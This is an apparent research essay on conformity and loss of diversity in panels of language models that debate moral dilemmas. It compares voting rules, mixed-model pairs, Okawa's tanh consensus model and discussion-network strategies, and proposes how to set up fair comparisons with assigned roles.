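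None of the tests focused on moral questions, but the experiments on independent answers are relevant to a moral panel. By default, the first model wrote an answer and the others mostly improved on it. Requiring every model to draft an answer alone raised accuracy by 3.3 points on one test. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when the models also stopped conversing and saw only one another's solutions between rounds. Telling the models to be critical made their answers equally varied but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. This is limited evidence for changing the protocol before assigning a critic. The Groningen protocol already has independent first votes, so it could gain only from limiting the conversation.

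Unanimity does have one advantage, on reading questions whose passage contained no answer. The strictest consensus rules scored best on these, presumably because every member had to accept a made-up answer before the group could give it. A moral panel could benefit in the same way if it were allowed to return "unresolved" whenever it failed to agree. The Groningen panel was told to converge and did not have that option.

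Another option is to keep the discussion but have the models vote privately afterwards. In Keshmirian's earlier experiment, people returned to their own views when they rated privately again, but the evidence for models is discouraging. The model groups that Keshmirian and colleagues tested already ended with private ratings, and the Utilitarian Boost still appeared, perhaps because the conversation was still in each model's input. In the wartime dialogue, both copies had reached 6 by the end of the discussion, and one then rose to 7 in private.

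Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting judgments before the models read one another's responses and counting later rounds "as arguments, not votes". By the second round, 62% to 69% of their groups' total loss of variety had occurred. Under this rule, the discussion would give a person reasons to read but would not affect the panel's vote.

Vote weights need to be chosen with care. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* mentions weighting votes by a member's confidence or its consistency across rounds. On the Groningen panel, weighting by consistency would have given the most influence to Grok, which rarely changed its vote and always saved the human over the animal.

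### Pairs of different models

Different models might moderate one another without any assigned roles. Keshmirian and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of models with models answering alone, and reported the results on a conference poster. The last column shows how often a pair would exceed a rating threshold that a lone model exceeds half the time.

| Pair | Shift in log-odds | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by | Chance of exceeding the threshold |
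|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | −0.30 | 0.74 | 43% |
| Two copies of the same model | +0.29 | 1.34 | 57% |
| Two models of different sizes | +1.40 | 4.06 | 80% |

The shift for groups of different models is close to the −0.323 shift for pairs of a deontologist and a utilitarian, although the researchers measured the pairs' shift from the first round of discussion. If both figures are reliable, adding a second model may have about as much effect as assigning two opposing roles.

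However, the poster doesn't name the models in each pair or explain how the researchers calculated the solo baseline for a mixed pair. Both matter because models' solo ratings can differ widely. On personal dilemmas, QwQ's average solo rating was 3.56 and GPT-4.1's was 2.66. That gap is 2.13 in log-odds, larger than any shift in the table. If these two models settled on the midpoint, 3.11, the pair's rating would be 0.45 points below QwQ's solo rating and 0.45 above GPT-4.1's, so the fair baseline is the average of the two solo ratings.

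The same problem could explain part of the very large shift in groups that mixed model sizes, if the smaller models already rated harm as more acceptable when alone. (The poster reports a test statistic of 9.28 for that shift, but its estimate and standard error give 8.2. The shift is large either way.) Mixing models looks promising, but "use different models" is too vague a safeguard, because one kind of mixing was associated with four times the odds of a higher rating.

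### Why differences can soften a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each member chooses between two options, scored −1 and +1, and m is the group's average. In a large group of identical members who see one another's choices, the next average is

m′ = tanh(cm + b).

Here c is the strength of conformity, which grows with the number of members each one reads, and b is the members' own lean. Both are divided by the amount of randomness in the answers, which the designer controls through the models' temperature. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

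Suppose the members have a slight lean of b = 0.05 and the group starts evenly split. If c is 0.5, the average settles at about 0.1, so 55% choose the favoured option. If c is 2, the average over six rounds is 0.05, 0.15, 0.33, 0.62, 0.86 and 0.94, by which point 97% choose it. Above the threshold of c = 1, conformity enlarges a small imbalance every round. In groups of three to ten members, the change around this threshold is gradual.

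Differences between members soften the transition further, because the group's response becomes an average of several curves. If half the members have a lean of +1 and half a lean of −1, all with c = 2, a small imbalance shrinks to 84% of its size each round, whereas in a group with no leans it would double. This is because members who favour an option have little room to move further towards it, and those who oppose it need a strong push to switch.

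This protection depends on members leaning in different directions. All five Groningen models already favoured humans over other species in their first votes. Okawa's equations would predict a near-absolute preference for humans if the models conformed strongly, even though they came from different developers. The panel did reach a near-absolute preference for humans.

Okawa tested the prediction with groups of three models on a choice with no right answer, while varying an artificial bias towards one option. Groups of identical models ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5. A group of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. The equations closely predicted the mixed group's results using only measurements from the identical groups. This is good support for the mechanism, though an average of −0.5 still means a three-to-one split.

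Giving copies of one model slightly different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance when groups recommended stocks or judged chatbots' answers. Varying the temperature needs no extra model calls. The Groningen researchers set the temperature to zero, where Okawa's theory predicts the strongest lock-in, so raising it is an obvious thing to try. But random answers pull every AMCE towards zero, even where people have strong preferences, so a noisier panel could look more moderate only because it made more mistakes.

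Okawa also estimated how strongly each model conforms and found that DeepSeek conformed most and the GPT models least. In the Groningen debates, however, DeepSeek rarely changed its vote, and GPT-4.1 mini had the highest adjusted odds of doing so. The results may differ because Okawa's models saw only one another's choices, without reasons. A conformity score from one protocol is therefore a poor basis for choosing panel members in another.

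### Changing who reads whom, and when

If conformity grows with the number of members each one reads, having each member read fewer others should preserve more variety. Fadel and colleagues tested three networks of 25 personas, all starting with an average variance of 0.573. The variance fell to 0.075 when every persona read all the others, and to 0.165 in a ring with a few shortcuts, where each read about six others. It fell to 0.097 in a network of two loosely linked blocks, even though each persona read only six or seven others, so the number of neighbours doesn't fully explain the loss of variety.

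They also tested three changes to the way personas reply:

- Private Anchor has each persona write a private reply as well as a public one. The program tells it how far to rely on its own view, and raises that figure when several neighbours appear to be following the group.
- Order-balanced debate removes names and near-duplicate arguments, and brings back arguments from a side that has almost vanished. Each persona answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders. Its position changes only if both answers move the same way, and then by the smaller amount. A persona that stays put for two rounds must also answer a devil's advocate.
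- Role-grounding asks each persona to begin with an observation from its own role, such as nurse or retiree, and to reason from that. It rules out agreement as a reason.

The table shows when the variance had fallen to half its starting value, on average over the runs where this happened.

| Strategy | Round when variance had halved | Final variance | Runs ending on one side, of 108 | Model calls in ten rounds |
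|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 0.113 | 53 | 250 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 3.88 | 0.179 | 46 | 1,125 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 2.85 | 0.169 | 36 | Same runs |
| Order-balanced debate | 3.95 | 0.226 | 5 | At least 475 |
| Role-grounding | 3.64 | 0.187 | 47 | 250 |

(The totals multiply the calls per persona by 25. The figure for order-balanced debate leaves out the devil's advocate and the model that scores positions.)

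Role-grounding delayed homogenization by 0.8 rounds with no extra model calls, but almost as many groups ended on one side as without it. Private Anchor used 4.5 times as many model calls as ordinary discussion, and its private replies lost half their variety as early as replies in discussions with no strategy. This is further evidence against relying on a private vote after discussion.

Order-balanced debate was the only one of the three that nearly eliminated one-sided endings. It also made the final positions less extreme than in the matching ordinary discussion in 91 of 108 runs. But it includes a devil's advocate, and Fadel and colleagues tested all its parts together, so that role may have produced much of the benefit. The rule about taking the smaller move also slows every change of mind, even when the argument for it is good.

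Delaying homogenization by one round is worthwhile only if the extra round of deliberation produces useful arguments. Otherwise, a designer can avoid the same amount of homogenization with less computation by stopping one round earlier.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, train two small neural networks to guide a discussion among models. After each round, their program measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are. One network uses these similarities to choose which other answers each model sees next, and the other adjusts how random each model's replies are. Both learn by trial and error from whether the group's final answer is correct.

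With copies of Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 72.3% on four maths tests, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a majority vote. It used about a third as much text as the debate but more than twice as much as the vote. Removing the network that chooses the reading reduced accuracy the most.

Moral dilemmas have no correct answers to train on. Rewarding closeness to the human baseline would train the networks to reproduce an average, while rewarding disagreement would train them to keep the models disagreeing however good the arguments were. An experimenter could train the networks on factual questions and then use them on moral ones, but nobody seems to have tested whether the training would carry over.

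### A fair comparison with roles

A comparison with assigned roles should give every condition the same number of model calls. Five models that vote and then debate for two rounds make 15 calls, and adding a dissenter raises this to 18, so the condition without a dissenter should get three more calls, such as for extra private votes. Keshmirian and colleagues had a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning to check whether longer reflection alone causes the Boost, but the poster's tables don't include the result. Later calls in a debate include longer transcripts, so the experimenter should also record the amount of text, and report any hours of human work separately.

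Every condition should also draw on the same set of models. Zohny's panels used one model for every persona and the Groningen panel used five models without roles, so comparing them would confuse the effect of roles with the effect of mixing models. Testing copies of one model and groups of different models, each with and without roles, would separate the two effects. The copies should come from each model in turn, and each model in the mixed groups should take each role in turn, because a role may work well in one model and hardly at all in another.

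The decision rule is the easiest thing to hold constant, because a program can store every private rating and apply the majority, median and mean to the same discussions afterwards. The instructions about reaching agreement also need to stay the same, because they can change how the models argue. If a mixed panel that votes before discussion drifts no further than a panel with assigned roles, a designer would have little reason to add roles to prevent extreme positions. Models with assigned roles might still raise arguments that the mixed panel misses.
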